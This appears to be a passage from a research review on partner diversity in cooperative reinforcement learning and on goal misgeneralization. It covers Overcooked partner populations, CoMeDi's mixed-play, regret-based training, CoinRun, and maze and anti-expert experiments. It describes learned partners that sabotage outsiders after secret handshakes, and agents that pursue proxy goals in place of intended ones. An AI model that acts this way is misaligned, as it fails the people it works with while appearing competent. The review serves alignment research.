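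Zhang and colleagues compared partner populations by this measure and also looked at the two most similar members of each. In Forced Coordination, the Maximum Entropy population had an overall divergence of 0.200, but its most similar pair differed by only 0.005, so at least two of its eight members were near duplicates.

E3T, the form of self-play with a partly random partner, has no stored population. The random moves create situations that ordinary self-play would miss, but the partner's deliberate moves still follow the agent's own convention. E3T therefore widens the range of states the agent sees more than it exposes the agent to clashing conventions. This makes its good results with people in Jha and colleagues' study hard to attribute to the kind of partner diversity the goal-learning argument depends on.

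Partners can also take different actions without requiring anything different from the agent. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh describe two pairs of cooks who divide the work the same way but walk different routes. If the pairs swap members, they make just as much soup, but a measure based on actions would still count the two pairs as very different.

In a game called Blind Bandits, two players repeatedly choose left or right without seeing each other's choices. Many pairs of policies, all compatible with one another, lead to one rewarded outcome. Only one convention leads to the other rewarded outcome, and it is incompatible with the rest. A method that rewards different actions typically finds several versions of the common solution and misses the rare one. An agent trained with the resulting partners would look well prepared but would fail with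 a partner who used the missing convention.

*Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) found the same problem in a game where two players must meet at one of several rewarded locations. Some methods produced partners that differed only superficially, which was not enough to train a robust agent. A better population included at least one partner heading for each rewarded location. Agents trained with such partners earned more reward with unfamiliar teammates in this game and in a foraging game.

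Both results suggest measuring variety by what partners require of the agent. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) builds on the minimum coverage set, the smallest set of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner. In the lever game, this set has ten members, because each lever needs a different response. In the onion-and-plate game with partners A and B, "bring what is missing" is a best response to both, so one policy is enough. Training with varied partners can lead an agent to a single rule only if one rule is a best response to all of them. Otherwise, the best possible training will produce something like a repertoire, even if the agent knows the goal perfectly.

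### Partners who learn to sabotage

If partners add useful variety only when they require different responses from the agent, they can be trained to be incompatible with each other. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul argue in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* (2023) that methods which only change partners' actions may find variations of one solution, because they use no information about the task's goal. They instead look for partners whose policies are incompatible. The usual method is to train one pair by self-play to find a convention, then train a second pair to score well together but badly with members of the first pair.

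This creates an incentive for what Sarkar and colleagues call handshakes. Suppose each new partner starts the game by putting a plate in an odd place and watching its teammate. If the teammate picks up the plate, as a copy of the partner would, the two make soup normally. If the teammate keeps fetching onions, as a stranger would, the partner does nothing for the rest of the game. The partner then scores well in self-play and very badly with outsiders, which is what training rewards, although it may make soup the same way as everyone else.

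Handshakes undermine the goal-learning argument in a way that ordinary conventions don't. The argument assumes that habits that work with every partner will replace habits that work with only a few. But training with saboteurs rewards an agent for learning each one's secret signal. The agent could learn many signals, such as putting plates in odd places, that wouldn't help it play with a person. A saboteur also stops serving the shared goal once it detects an outsider, even though the game would still reward both players for soup.

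The remedy, which Sarkar and colleagues call mixed-play, removes the partner's certainty about whom it is playing with. Each mixed-play game starts with moves drawn at random from self-play and play with an outsider. At an unannounced moment, it switches entirely to self-play, and from then on the pair earns the normal reward. A partner that sabotages the game after a failed handshake may find itself playing with its own copy a moment later and lose reward. To train a new convention π_n, their method, called CoMeDi, maximises

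$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*)+\beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*)$$

where π\* is the earlier convention most compatible with the new one, and *J_M* is the expected reward after the switch in mixed-play. The weight α controls how strongly training favours incompatibility, and β controls the pressure to act in good faith.

The test of the remedy used a game on a line with five positions. Two players must both move at every step, and they earn a high reward if they land on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The first convention, found by self-play, earned 2.0. With β at 0, the second pair stepped off the line in 16% of games with a member of the first pair, and earned only 1.62 with each other because they used some of their moves for handshakes. With β at 0.5, nobody stepped off and the second pair earned 2.0. A β of 1 was too high. In 24% of cross-play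 games the players scored a perfect 2.0 together, so the new convention was often compatible with the first.

Training with good-faith partners also helped agents play with people. In Coordination Ring, 25 people averaged a score of 3.68 with an agent trained on CoMeDi's conventions and 2.48 with one trained on conventions made without mixed-play. An agent trained on partners with statistically different actions scored 2.24, and a self-play agent scored 2.08. People who played with an expert human partner averaged 3.25.

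It is less clear that the variety of conventions explains the result. Sarkar and colleagues used a classifier to match what the CoMeDi agent saw during its games with people to its eight training conventions. Of 5,000 observations, 2,349 matched one convention with a probability above 50%, and half of those matched the first, which came from ordinary self-play. Three conventions were never the best match. Twenty of the 25 people mostly followed the first convention, yet the plain self-play agent had the lowest score. Some people may have adapted to the CoMeDi agent, and no one followed a single convention throughout. The researchers credit the agent's success both to knowing several conventions and to being able to handle departures from them.

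Mixed-play also exposes partners to states that two mismatched players create, much as Gessler and colleagues did with their saved starting states. This wider coverage could account for some of the gain over the version without mixed-play. The repertoire account could also explain why the final agent did best with people, since its training teaches a repertoire fairly directly. The agent learned by self-play while imitating the moves of all eight conventions, and Sarkar and colleagues say it can be approximated as a set of experts with a gate that selects among them.

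### Specialists, and partners chosen for difficulty

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, in *Diversity Is Not All You Need* (2024), argue that partners should also be specialists. Their test is a version of Overcooked with several recipes, and they describe each game by the recipe *X* that the pair completes. The diversity of a population is the entropy of *X* over all its members. Its specialisation is minus the average entropy of *X* for each pair π taken separately. Adding the two gives the mutual information between the recipe and the pair, which is how much knowing the pair reveals about the recipe:

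$$I(X;\pi)=H(X)-H(X\mid\pi)$$

Suppose there are four recipes. If every pair picks one at random, the population is as diverse as possible, with an entropy of 2 bits, but so is each pair, so the mutual information between pair and recipe is zero. If each pair always makes its own recipe, the population's entropy is still 2 bits, but the mutual information is also 2 bits. An agent gains nothing from finding out who its partner is in the first population, but in the second it will fail with most partners unless it finds out.

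Their third measure, overfitness, is how often a partner fails when paired with an ideal generalist, an agent that can work with any reasonable convention. Training for incompatibility produces partners that are diverse and specialised but overfit. Mixed-play reduces the overfitness, but the partners may lose their specialisation. Charakorn and colleagues instead train new partners to earn reward together with the overfit ones, which encourages the new partners to steer the old ones back towards cooperation. Another version also transfers the old partners' behaviour directly to the new ones, to stabilise training. The researchers report that the resulting populations keep the useful specialisation, lose the overfitness and produce more robust agents than the original populations did.

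These results qualify the argument that training with many partners teaches an agent the shared goal, because training with specialists discourages fixed habits more strongly but also makes it more useful to recognize partners. An agent trained with recipe specialists could become more robust either by learning to make whatever soup the kitchen still needs or by learning to identify the onion-soup cook and assist.

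GOAT, a method that Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2025, chooses partners according to where the agent has most to gain. It looks for partners with high regret, meaning a large gap between the score a partner could achieve with a suitable teammate and the score the agent achieves with that partner:

$$\mathrm{regret}(\pi_c,\pi_p)=\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\pi_p)-J(\pi_c,\pi_p)$$

A partner who blocks a doorway for the whole game gives the agent a very low score, but any other teammate would also score low, so regret is small. Choosing partners by regret therefore avoids such blockers, which choosing by the agent's worst score would favour. Choosing by regret can still favour partners who require a handshake, because a teammate who knows the signal would score very well with them, so regret is high. GOAT limits this risk by drawing partners from a frozen generative model trained on cooperative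 behaviour, so the search can't produce new forms of sabotage.

### When the most varied population did worst

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues tested the prediction most directly in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026). They used quality-diversity search, which looks for many different solutions and keeps the best of each kind. The search sorted teams of cooks by how often each team picked up onions, picked up dishes and put ingredients in a pot. Dividing each count into ten ranges gave 1,000 possible kinds of team, and the search evaluated 25,000 candidates to fill them. It also created new teams by swapping members between existing ones.

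The comparison included four other populations of 36 partners each. One came from Fictitious Co-Play and another from Maximum Entropy training. The third came from TrajeDi, which rewards partners for following different trajectories. The fourth came from HSP, which trained each partner on a random mixture of rewards for sub-tasks, so one might be rewarded for fetching onions and another for handling plates.

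A new agent trained with each population, using the same learning method and three random seeds. Each agent then played in six kitchens with unfamiliar partners from *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. Hedayatian and colleagues measured skill variety by how much the training teams' average scores varied. To measure behavioural variety, they counted how often each team completed each sub-task and calculated the spread of these counts.

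| Training population | Variety of skill | Variety of sub-tasks | Cost of swapping partners | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 16.4 | 7.5 | 11.8 | 0.38 |
| Maximum Entropy | 17.0 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 16.2 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 0.46 |
| HSP | 14.3 | 8.6 | 32.8 | 0.51 |
| Quality-diversity | 4.8 | 10.3 | −8.6 | 0.24 |

The quality-diversity population had the most varied behaviour and produced the worst agent. Across the five populations, score with strangers had a rank correlation of −0.4 with sub-task variety and 0.3 with variety of skill. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

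This counts against the simple prediction that any increase in variety will help. However, although the new population behaved in more varied ways, it had far less variety of skill than the others. Variety of skill had been critical to Fictitious Co-Play, where agents trained only with experts did badly. The researchers also made every member of the new population by starting from the same trained agent and changing the last layer of its network, so cooks who pick up very different numbers of onions could still share that agent's routes and timing. The population may therefore have lacked variety in something that mattered more than what the researchers counted.

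Hedayatian and colleagues propose another explanation, which is that populations help when they teach the agent to model its partners. To test this, they paired each trained agent with one training partner for the first half of a game and another for the second half. If *J_ii* is the average score when partner *i* stays for the whole game, and *J_ij* is the score when partner *j* takes over halfway, the cost of the swap is

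$$\Delta_{ij}=J_{ii}-J_{ij}$$

averaged over all pairs of partners. An agent that has formed an expectation of its first partner should do worse when the partner changes. This cost ranked the populations in nearly the same order as the scores with strangers, with a correlation of 0.7. For the quality-diversity population, the cost was negative, and the researchers suspect that its agent had learned to play the same way with everyone.

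With only five populations, a correlation of 0.7 is weak evidence. Of the 120 ways to rank five items, 14 give a correlation at least that high, so chance alone would produce one about 12% of the time. The correlation also depends on HSP at the top and quality-diversity at the bottom. Among the other three, the agent from Fictitious Co-Play lost the most from a swap but scored the lowest with strangers. HSP also had an advantage, because *ZSC-Eval* trains its test partners on random mixtures of sub-task rewards, which is similar to how HSP makes its training partners. HSP's agent may have done well because the strangers resembled the partners it trained with.

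Performance could also drop after a swap for reasons other than the agent's expectations. The new partner takes over a kitchen that somebody else arranged and may itself get stuck. An agent that noticed the change at once and adjusted would lose little performance, so the measure could give a low value to the most adaptable agent.

The swap test also gives some evidence about what agents learn from varied partners. Suppose partner A plays the first five of ten rounds of the onion-and-plate game and partner B plays the rest. An agent with a repertoire that identifies its partner only at the start would keep bringing plates after the swap and lose five points, while an agent that checks the counter before each round would lose none. HSP's agent did best with strangers but also lost the most from swaps, which fits a repertoire better than a single rule about the state of the kitchen. An agent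 whose goal is to serve soup might also form expectations about its partner and need time to revise them, so the result isn't evidence that HSP's agent failed to learn the goal, but it gives little support to the argument that it did.

### What a high score reveals about the goal

How much a score with strangers reveals depends on how a cook with a different goal would have scored. Let *G* be the aim of serving soup and *G′* the aim of filling pots. After a score *x*, the odds between them are

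$$\frac{P(G\mid x)}{P(G'\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid G)}{P(x\mid G')}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(G')}$$

With partners who all plate promptly, the first ratio on the right is about 1, so the score barely changes the odds. The ratio is large in trials with partners who hardly ever plate, such as Strouse and colleagues' untrained agents. Averaging such trials with others can hide the difference, since a few failures with partners who don't plate lower the mean only slightly when most partners do.

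Testing an agent with new partners, however many, cannot rule out some other explanations of its success. The Fictitious Co-Play agent in Zhang and colleagues' foraging game failed when the goals moved, and it may have learned to go to particular squares. Testing it with more strangers would not have revealed this while the goals stayed in place.

Strouse and colleagues' method needs a known and fixed reward function, and they say their agents are designed to collaborate on one task, not to infer what people want in general. They add that the method doesn't guarantee that an agent's policy will match its partners' preferences, intentions or welfare. For example, a person who cared more about a clear kitchen than another soup could play 20 games with their agent, deliver more soups than with any other partner, and still not get a clear kitchen.

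## What goal misgeneralization experiments show about variation

Experiments on goal misgeneralization test an agent in situations where two goals that earned equal reward in training call for different actions. Comparing agents trained under different conditions shows which kinds of variation change the goal an agent learns. Most of these experiments involve a single agent, but one includes a partner and is the closest to the cooperative case.

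### A guide that goes the wrong way

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained an agent to pick up information by watching another player in a game. The game takes place in a simulated three-dimensional world with bumpy ground, obstacles and several coloured spheres. At the start of each game, the computer scatters the spheres and picks a secret cyclic order. A player earns 1 point for the first sphere it enters and 1 for each later sphere in the right order, and loses 1 for a sphere out of order. Either direction round the cycle counts as right, so a player who guesses an order has a one in three chance of being right with four spheres and one in twelve with five.

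In training, the agent shared the world with an "expert bot", a scripted player that knew the order. The two players earned points separately, so this isn't strictly a cooperative game. The agent got no reward for staying close to the bot, but following it meant the agent didn't have to guess the order. The bot vanished from the agent's view at random moments, which the researchers call expert dropout, and the agent had to continue from memory.

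Shah and colleagues paired the trained agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. They ran 100 games with each type of bot, in worlds with obstacles and five spheres, and kept the bot in view throughout. The agent followed the anti-expert and was penalized repeatedly. It scored far worse than it would have by standing still or moving at random, which usually earns 0 or 1 in this game. Under the scoring rules, a follower that enters 20 spheres with an anti-expert gains 1 point for the first and loses 1 for each of the other 19, finishing on −18.

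The agent could have noticed the problem, because its observations include its most recent reward. With five spheres, the anti-expert's moves even reveal the right order. After a penalty, two of the other four spheres count as right and two as wrong. If the order is red, blue, green, yellow, pink, then an anti-expert that visits every sphere and makes only wrong moves must go red, green, pink, blue, yellow and back to red, or the reverse. An agent seeking reward could find the right order by avoiding every move the anti-expert makes.

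The test is good evidence that the agent wasn't pursuing points, even if it couldn't have earned many without help. It may never have learned to work out an order by itself. Bhoopchand and colleagues show it failing to solve the task when no bot is present, and the only capabilities Shah and colleagues list for it are moving through the world and imitating another player. But a lack of capability doesn't explain why the agent kept following the bot, because leaving it and standing still takes no skill and would have scored better.

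The agent's training may partly explain why the penalties didn't stop it from following the anti-expert. The expert bot was nearly perfect, so the agent would have lost points in training mainly when it strayed from the bot's route, and the best response was to return to the bot. An agent that had learned this response would follow an anti-expert even more closely after each penalty.

### What varied in the agent's training

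The agent had trained with a lot of variation. The positions of the spheres and the secret order changed from game to game. The researchers also varied the size of the world, the terrain, the obstacles, the bot's speed and how often it disappeared.

This training made the agent good at following partners it had never met. It could follow recordings of a human player and remember the route afterwards. The researchers also tested it with a bot that made some random movements, which they had never done in training. The agent could still learn and remember the route until the noise exceeded 30%, and could follow the bot even at 50%. It scored well with these unfamiliar partners, but all of them, even the clumsy ones, were heading for the right spheres.

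Dropout was a more targeted kind of variation. If the bot is always there, an agent can score well just by staying near it. An agent that Bhoopchand and colleagues trained without dropout did this, and couldn't keep up its score once the bot had left. With dropout, the agent had to learn the bot's route, but that route was still always correct during training. When the researchers had a bot demonstrate a wrong route for half a game and then leave, the agent trained with dropout kept following the wrong route by itself. An agent trained without dropout would probably have stopped, because it wouldn't have remembered the route. Dropout had taught the agent to remember routes, and in this test that made it lose points for longer.

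Varied environments also had an unexpected effect. To measure how much the agent relied on the expert, the researchers compared its scores in three conditions:

$$\mathrm{CT}=\frac{A_{\text{full}}+A_{\text{half}}-2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

Here *A*_full is the agent's score when the expert stays for the whole game, *A*_half is its score when the expert leaves halfway, *A*_solo is its score with no expert, and *E* is the expert's own score. An agent that ignores the expert scores about 0 on this measure. An agent that can only follow scores about 0.75, because it earns nothing after the expert leaves halfway. An agent that follows and then remembers perfectly scores about 1.

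In a small, flat world with four spheres and no obstacles, the measure rose to 0.75 and then towards 1 during training. It then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to try the spheres in different orders, see which orders earned points and continue without help. When the worlds instead grew larger during training, the measure stayed above 0.7 and the agent never became independent.

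The comparison shows that adding variation can keep an agent relying on a shortcut it would otherwise stop using. The independent agent in the small world might well have ignored an anti-expert, since it could already check an order against its own score. This doesn't mean that varied environments generally make agents more dependent on their partners. The researchers wanted an agent that learns from others, so they made the worlds harder when the measure was high and easier when it was low. Trying out orders also takes longer in a large world, which makes following more worthwhile.

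### Training with guides that have other aims

Bhoopchand and colleagues call their agent's failure unsurprising, because it had trained only with near-perfect experts. They suggest training with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones whose objectives differ from the agent's. They hypothesize that such an agent would learn which partners to copy and when to explore for itself. Shah and colleagues repeat the suggestion, but they test more varied training on a different agent, which plays alone.

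A rough calculation shows why partners with other objectives should help. Suppose a share *p* of the guides lead the wrong way, and that following earns 1 point per sphere with a good guide and loses 1 with a bad one. An agent could always follow, or it could follow until the first penalty and then stop. Ignoring the cost of that first penalty, the average points per sphere are

$$\underbrace{(1-p)-p}_{\text{always follow}}=1-2p,\qquad\underbrace{(1-p)+0}_{\text{follow until penalised}}=1-p$$

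The difference is *p*, the same pressure against a shortcut as in the onion-and-plate game. In the agent's actual training *p* was 0, so checking the guide against the score earned nothing extra. The calculation also suggests that with a few bad guides, the agent would earn more by paying attention to penalties, but wouldn't learn to ignore partners altogether. Until half the guides are bad, always following earns more than standing still, which earns 0.

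Noisy experts put less pressure on the agent, because an expert that sometimes wanders off is still a good guide on average, and an agent that always follows it loses little. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) describes training with an expert whose behaviour includes an adjustable amount of random noise. The noise is meant to teach the agent that others may be wrong, so that it becomes selective about whom to learn from. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested agents in a new maze with two randomly moving players alongside the experts, and the agents still did better than the baselines.

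These experiments do not test the more important half of the proposal. An agent can easily tell a randomly moving player from one that heads straight for its goals. But a partner that heads straight for the wrong spheres looks exactly like an expert until the penalties arrive, so the agent can identify it only by attending to its own reward.

### Moving the coin

The clearest comparisons between kinds of variation come from agents that play alone. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization.

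Training on the 100,000 levels made the agent very good at getting through levels it had never seen. But the coin was at the end of every training level, so the agent could earn full reward without learning anything about coins. Langosco and colleagues then trained other agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 of the 100,000, greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin, and raising the percentage reduced it further.

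The incentive to learn anything else was small, since an agent that always runs to the end can lose at most 10 points in each of those levels, an average of at most 0.2 points per level across all of training. A rare exception can evidently change what an agent learns, provided the agent trains long enough to meet it many times.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, an agent with a memory, and a pool of almost 100 million training levels. With the coin always at the end of the level, training on a thousand times as many levels made no apparent difference to the goal the agent learned. The agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it collected a misplaced coin only when it happened to run into it. Langosco and colleagues' agent had responded to the coin slightly more, missing it somewhat less often than they would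 expect from an agent that couldn't see it.

Shah and colleagues also trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of a level, and it went on to collect them anywhere in a level. Learned responses to familiar coin positions can't fully explain this, because no coin had appeared in the first four fifths during training. The result is some of the best evidence that variation can teach an agent the intended goal and not just how to handle more cases. The agent may still have learned something less general, such as "run right, but go to a coin if one appears". It would pass the test with this rule because running right takes it across the whole level.

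### Which link the variation breaks

Langosco and colleagues found a shortcut that was harder to remove in a maze where the agent is a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner even if the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

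The agent probably goes to the corner first because it loses little reward by doing so when the cheese is always nearby. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that runs past a misplaced coin loses the whole reward. How strongly training discourages a shortcut therefore depends on how much reward the agent loses when the shortcut fails, as well as how often it fails. Training with a few cheese positions far from the corner may teach the agent to seek the cheese better than training with many positions close to the corner.

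Another maze experiment removed location as a clue. The mouse trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in a different place each time. Langosco and colleagues then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out trials where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The mouse had learned from the random positions to look for the object, but the training reward was equally consistent with looking for its colour or its shape.

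It can also be hard to tell which shortcut an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. To test the actor, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through it and kept running right in all 114 cases. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward. If experimenters had seen only the critic's estimates and trained a new agent with the wall in different places, that agent might still have learned to run right.

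Langosco and colleagues also argue that goal misgeneralization requires a varied training environment. Without one, an agent tends to memorise a sequence of moves and fails incompetently when anything changes. With enough variation, its skills carry over to new situations, but so does any shortcut that still worked throughout training. The agent that followed the anti-expert likewise kept its skills. It crossed unfamiliar terrain, got round obstacles and kept up with another player, and lost many points as a result.

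### Monsters, shields and longer games

Variation in things other than layouts or partners can also change the learned goal. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent on a 14-by-14 grid earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which are used up after destroying one monster each. Shields earn no points themselves, so the agent should collect them while monsters are around and then concentrate on apples.

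Each game began with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Some agents trained on games of 25 steps, others on games of 100 or 200, and all of them trained for at least 3 billion steps. The researchers tested them in games of 200 steps. Trained agents had often destroyed all the monsters by about step 25. Agents trained on 25-step games kept collecting shields after that and gathered fewer apples than the others. Agents trained on 100-step games behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step games. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields no more often than an agent moving at random.

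In the short games, monsters were nearly always present, so "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" led to much the same behaviour. Longer games extended state coverage specifically to the later period, when the monsters were gone and only the second rule still worked well. A larger grid with more arrangements of monsters would also have shown the agent many new states, but it wouldn't have helped if the monsters were still there when each game ended.

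The agents from the short games also ended up between the two goals, collecting fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have. An agent can therefore learn the intended goal only partly, and a small amount of the right variation may leave it with a mixture of goals.

Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern without reinforcement learning, in the language model Gopher. They gave it ten worked arithmetic problems, each with exactly two unknown letters whose values the model had to ask for. It also handled problems with one or three unknowns. But when a problem had none, as in 6 + 2, it tended to ask a needless question such as "What's 6?" before answering. The letters and numbers varied across the examples, but every example included a question, so always asking at least one question was consistent with all of them.

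### How common the telling cases have to be

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a follow-up paper, turns these observations into a theory. It considers an intended goal and a proxy goal that rewards nearly the same behaviour in training. A level is "distinguishing" if some policy that is ideal for the proxy does badly on the intended goal. In all other levels, every policy that is ideal for the proxy is also ideal for the intended goal, so training there can't discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy.

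Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and suppose that scores run from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues only the proxy loses at most 1 in the distinguishing levels and nothing elsewhere. If *V* is the average score on the intended goal, π\* the best policy and π̃ the policy that pursues the proxy, then

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\tilde\pi)\le\alpha\cdot 1+(1-\alpha)\cdot 0=\alpha$$

Real training never finds the exact best policy. If it stops within ε of the best average score, and α is at most ε, it may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which policies the learning method tends to find first.

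The researchers tested this in three maze games with a mouse, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. The ordinary method, which they called domain randomization, draws levels at random from a fixed mixture. In one game the proxy was a corner that usually held the cheese, and in another it was a dish that usually lay beside the cheese. The third game, Keys and Chests, extended an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues. The mouse earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. If keys are scarce in training, the mouse learns to collect every key it can find, and it keeps doing so in mazes with far more keys than chests.

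| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | Run to the right | 2%, with no smaller share tested except zero |
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Go to the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

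Training with 2% distinguishing levels worked in CoinRun, but that result does not hold for every game. In two of the new games, agents that trained on a small share of distinguishing levels still learned the proxy. They scored well in ordinary levels and very well on the proxy in distinguishing ones, which indicates that they had the skills but used them for the wrong goal. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish game.

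The same could happen in a partner population, as in the onion-and-plate game, if partners who expose a shortcut are rare and training picks partners at random.

### Searching for the cases where the proxy fails

The proposed remedy is to favour levels with high regret instead of drawing levels from a fixed mixture. The regret *G*(π; θ) is the gap between the best possible score in level θ and policy π's score there. GOAT also uses regret to choose partners.

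A mouse that goes to the empty corner has high regret whenever it could have reached cheese elsewhere. Training on high-regret levels therefore gives the mouse more levels where going to the corner fails, and nobody has to know in advance that the corner is the problem.

The aim is the policy whose worst regret over all levels is as small as possible, which is called minimax regret. If the agent can see which level it is in, one policy can play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so for any mixture Λ of levels it later meets,

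$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\left[G(\pi;\theta)\right]\le\varepsilon$$

Such a policy can't do badly on the intended goal, even if every later level is a distinguishing one. Unlike the guarantee for average scores, this guarantee doesn't depend on how common distinguishing levels were in the original mixture.

Actual methods only approximate this. One stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also creates new levels by making small changes to stored ones. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10%. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best score for each level, it learned the intended goal in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000.

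The results were less reliable without exact scores. The practical method estimates the best possible score in a level from the highest score the agent has achieved there. In Keys and Chests, the agent rarely reached a high score in distinguishing levels by chance, so the method underestimated how much the agent could improve in them. ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training.

When the training mixture contained no levels that separated the cheese from the corner, most of the methods could not introduce them. ACCEL could still succeed if its changes to levels could create such levels. The reward also had to be correct in those unusual levels, which the researchers acknowledge may not hold in practice.

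The guarantee is weaker when regret is used to choose partners rather than levels, because an agent usually can't see at the start of a game what kind of partner it has. In the lever game, no policy can have zero regret with every partner, since the agent has to choose before its partner reveals a preference. A modified guarantee that allows for this unavoidable regret still holds with hidden information.

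More recent work studies features of training other than the share of distinguishing cases. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents from more than 100 training procedures, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. The aim is to use an agent's training to predict which goal it will pursue in a new environment. Some procedures train the agent in stages with different goals, and according to the paper, little is known about how such sequences affect later behaviour. An agent might therefore learn a different goal from the same levels or partners if it met them in a different order.

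However, more variation of the same kind does not protect against learning the wrong goal if no training situation distinguishes it from the right one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves this for two goals that have exactly the same best policies in every training environment but call for very different behaviour elsewhere. A training method that selects only for competence and good performance in those environments may return an agent that pursues the wrong goal. The agent that followed its guide was close to this situation, because every expert bot it trained with knew the right order.

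## Goals that varied partners cannot tell apart, and an experiment that could

Suppose a cook trains with a thousand partners who differ in their routes, timing, skill and conventions, but who all want soup and play sensibly. The cook might learn to get soup served, to help its partner get whatever the partner wants, or to do whichever job the partner leaves open. With any of these partners, all three aims lead to the same actions and earn the same reward, so adding another thousand who also want soup and play sensibly wouldn't distinguish the aims.

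### A partner who puts the onion in the bin

The onion-and-plate game can separate these aims if we give the agent enough time to bring both items itself and add a bin to the kitchen. As before, partner A brings the onion and partner B brings the plate. A role-filling agent watches which item its partner picks up and fetches the other one. This earns 1 with both partners, so an agent that trains with them never needs to make a second trip.

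Partner D picks up an onion and drops it in the bin, mistaking the bin for the counter. The role-filling agent sees its partner carrying an onion, brings a plate and stops. The counter then holds a plate but no onion, and the pair earns 0. An agent that aims for soup brings the plate, sees that the onion is still missing and fetches one, so the pair earns 1.

The role-filling agent fails despite having the skills it needs, since it carried plates when it trained with A and onions when it trained with B. An agent trained only with A might never have picked up an onion, and its failure would then be weak evidence about its goal. Varied partners are therefore useful for this test even if they don't teach the goal, because they make the agent less likely to fail for lack of skill.

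A partner who stands still would be a weaker test. It leaves both jobs open, so an agent that fills open roles would do both and earn 1. For a stronger test, the partner has to appear to do its job while failing to do it. The untrained partners in Fictitious Co-Play may sometimes do this by accident, when they pick up an onion and walk away with it.

Pairing the agent with D doesn't show whether its goal is to make soup or to help its partner. An agent that wants to help, and sees the trip to the bin as a mistake, would also make the soup. Telling these goals apart requires a partner who wants something else, such as E, who puts lettuce on the counter and wants a plate for a salad. The agent earns no reward for the salad.

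| Partner | Agent that aims for soup | Agent that aims to help | Agent that fills the open role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brings the onion | Brings a plate: 1 | Brings a plate: 1 | Brings a plate: 1 |
| B brings the plate | Brings an onion: 1 | Brings an onion: 1 | Brings an onion: 1 |
| D drops the onion in the bin | Brings both: 1 | Brings both: 1 | Brings a plate: 0 |
| E wants a salad | Brings both: 1 | Brings a plate for the salad: 0 | Brings a plate for the salad: 0 |

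If a share *d* of the training partners behave like D and a share *e* like E, the average rewards are

$$\underbrace{1}_{\text{aim for soup}},\qquad\underbrace{1-e}_{\text{help the partner}},\qquad\underbrace{1-d-e}_{\text{fill the open role}}$$

In a population of sensible soup-lovers, *d* and *e* are both 0 and the averages are equal, however many partners there are. The agent that kept following its guide into penalties had trained under similar conditions, since none of its guides in training led it wrong. Adding sensible partners can even weaken the pressure to learn the goal. One D lowers a role-filling agent's average by 0.1 per game in a population of ten partners, but by only 0.01 in a population of a hundred.

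### What researchers usually hold constant

Research on ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent joins unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination, assumes these constants. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists collaborative behaviour by the teammates among the field's key assumptions. According to *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023), earlier work also assumed that the agent knew both the task and how its teammates behave, so it only had to work out its best role. Filling a role is correct under those assumptions, so we can't expect the resulting agents to show whether they would put the outcome ahead of the role.

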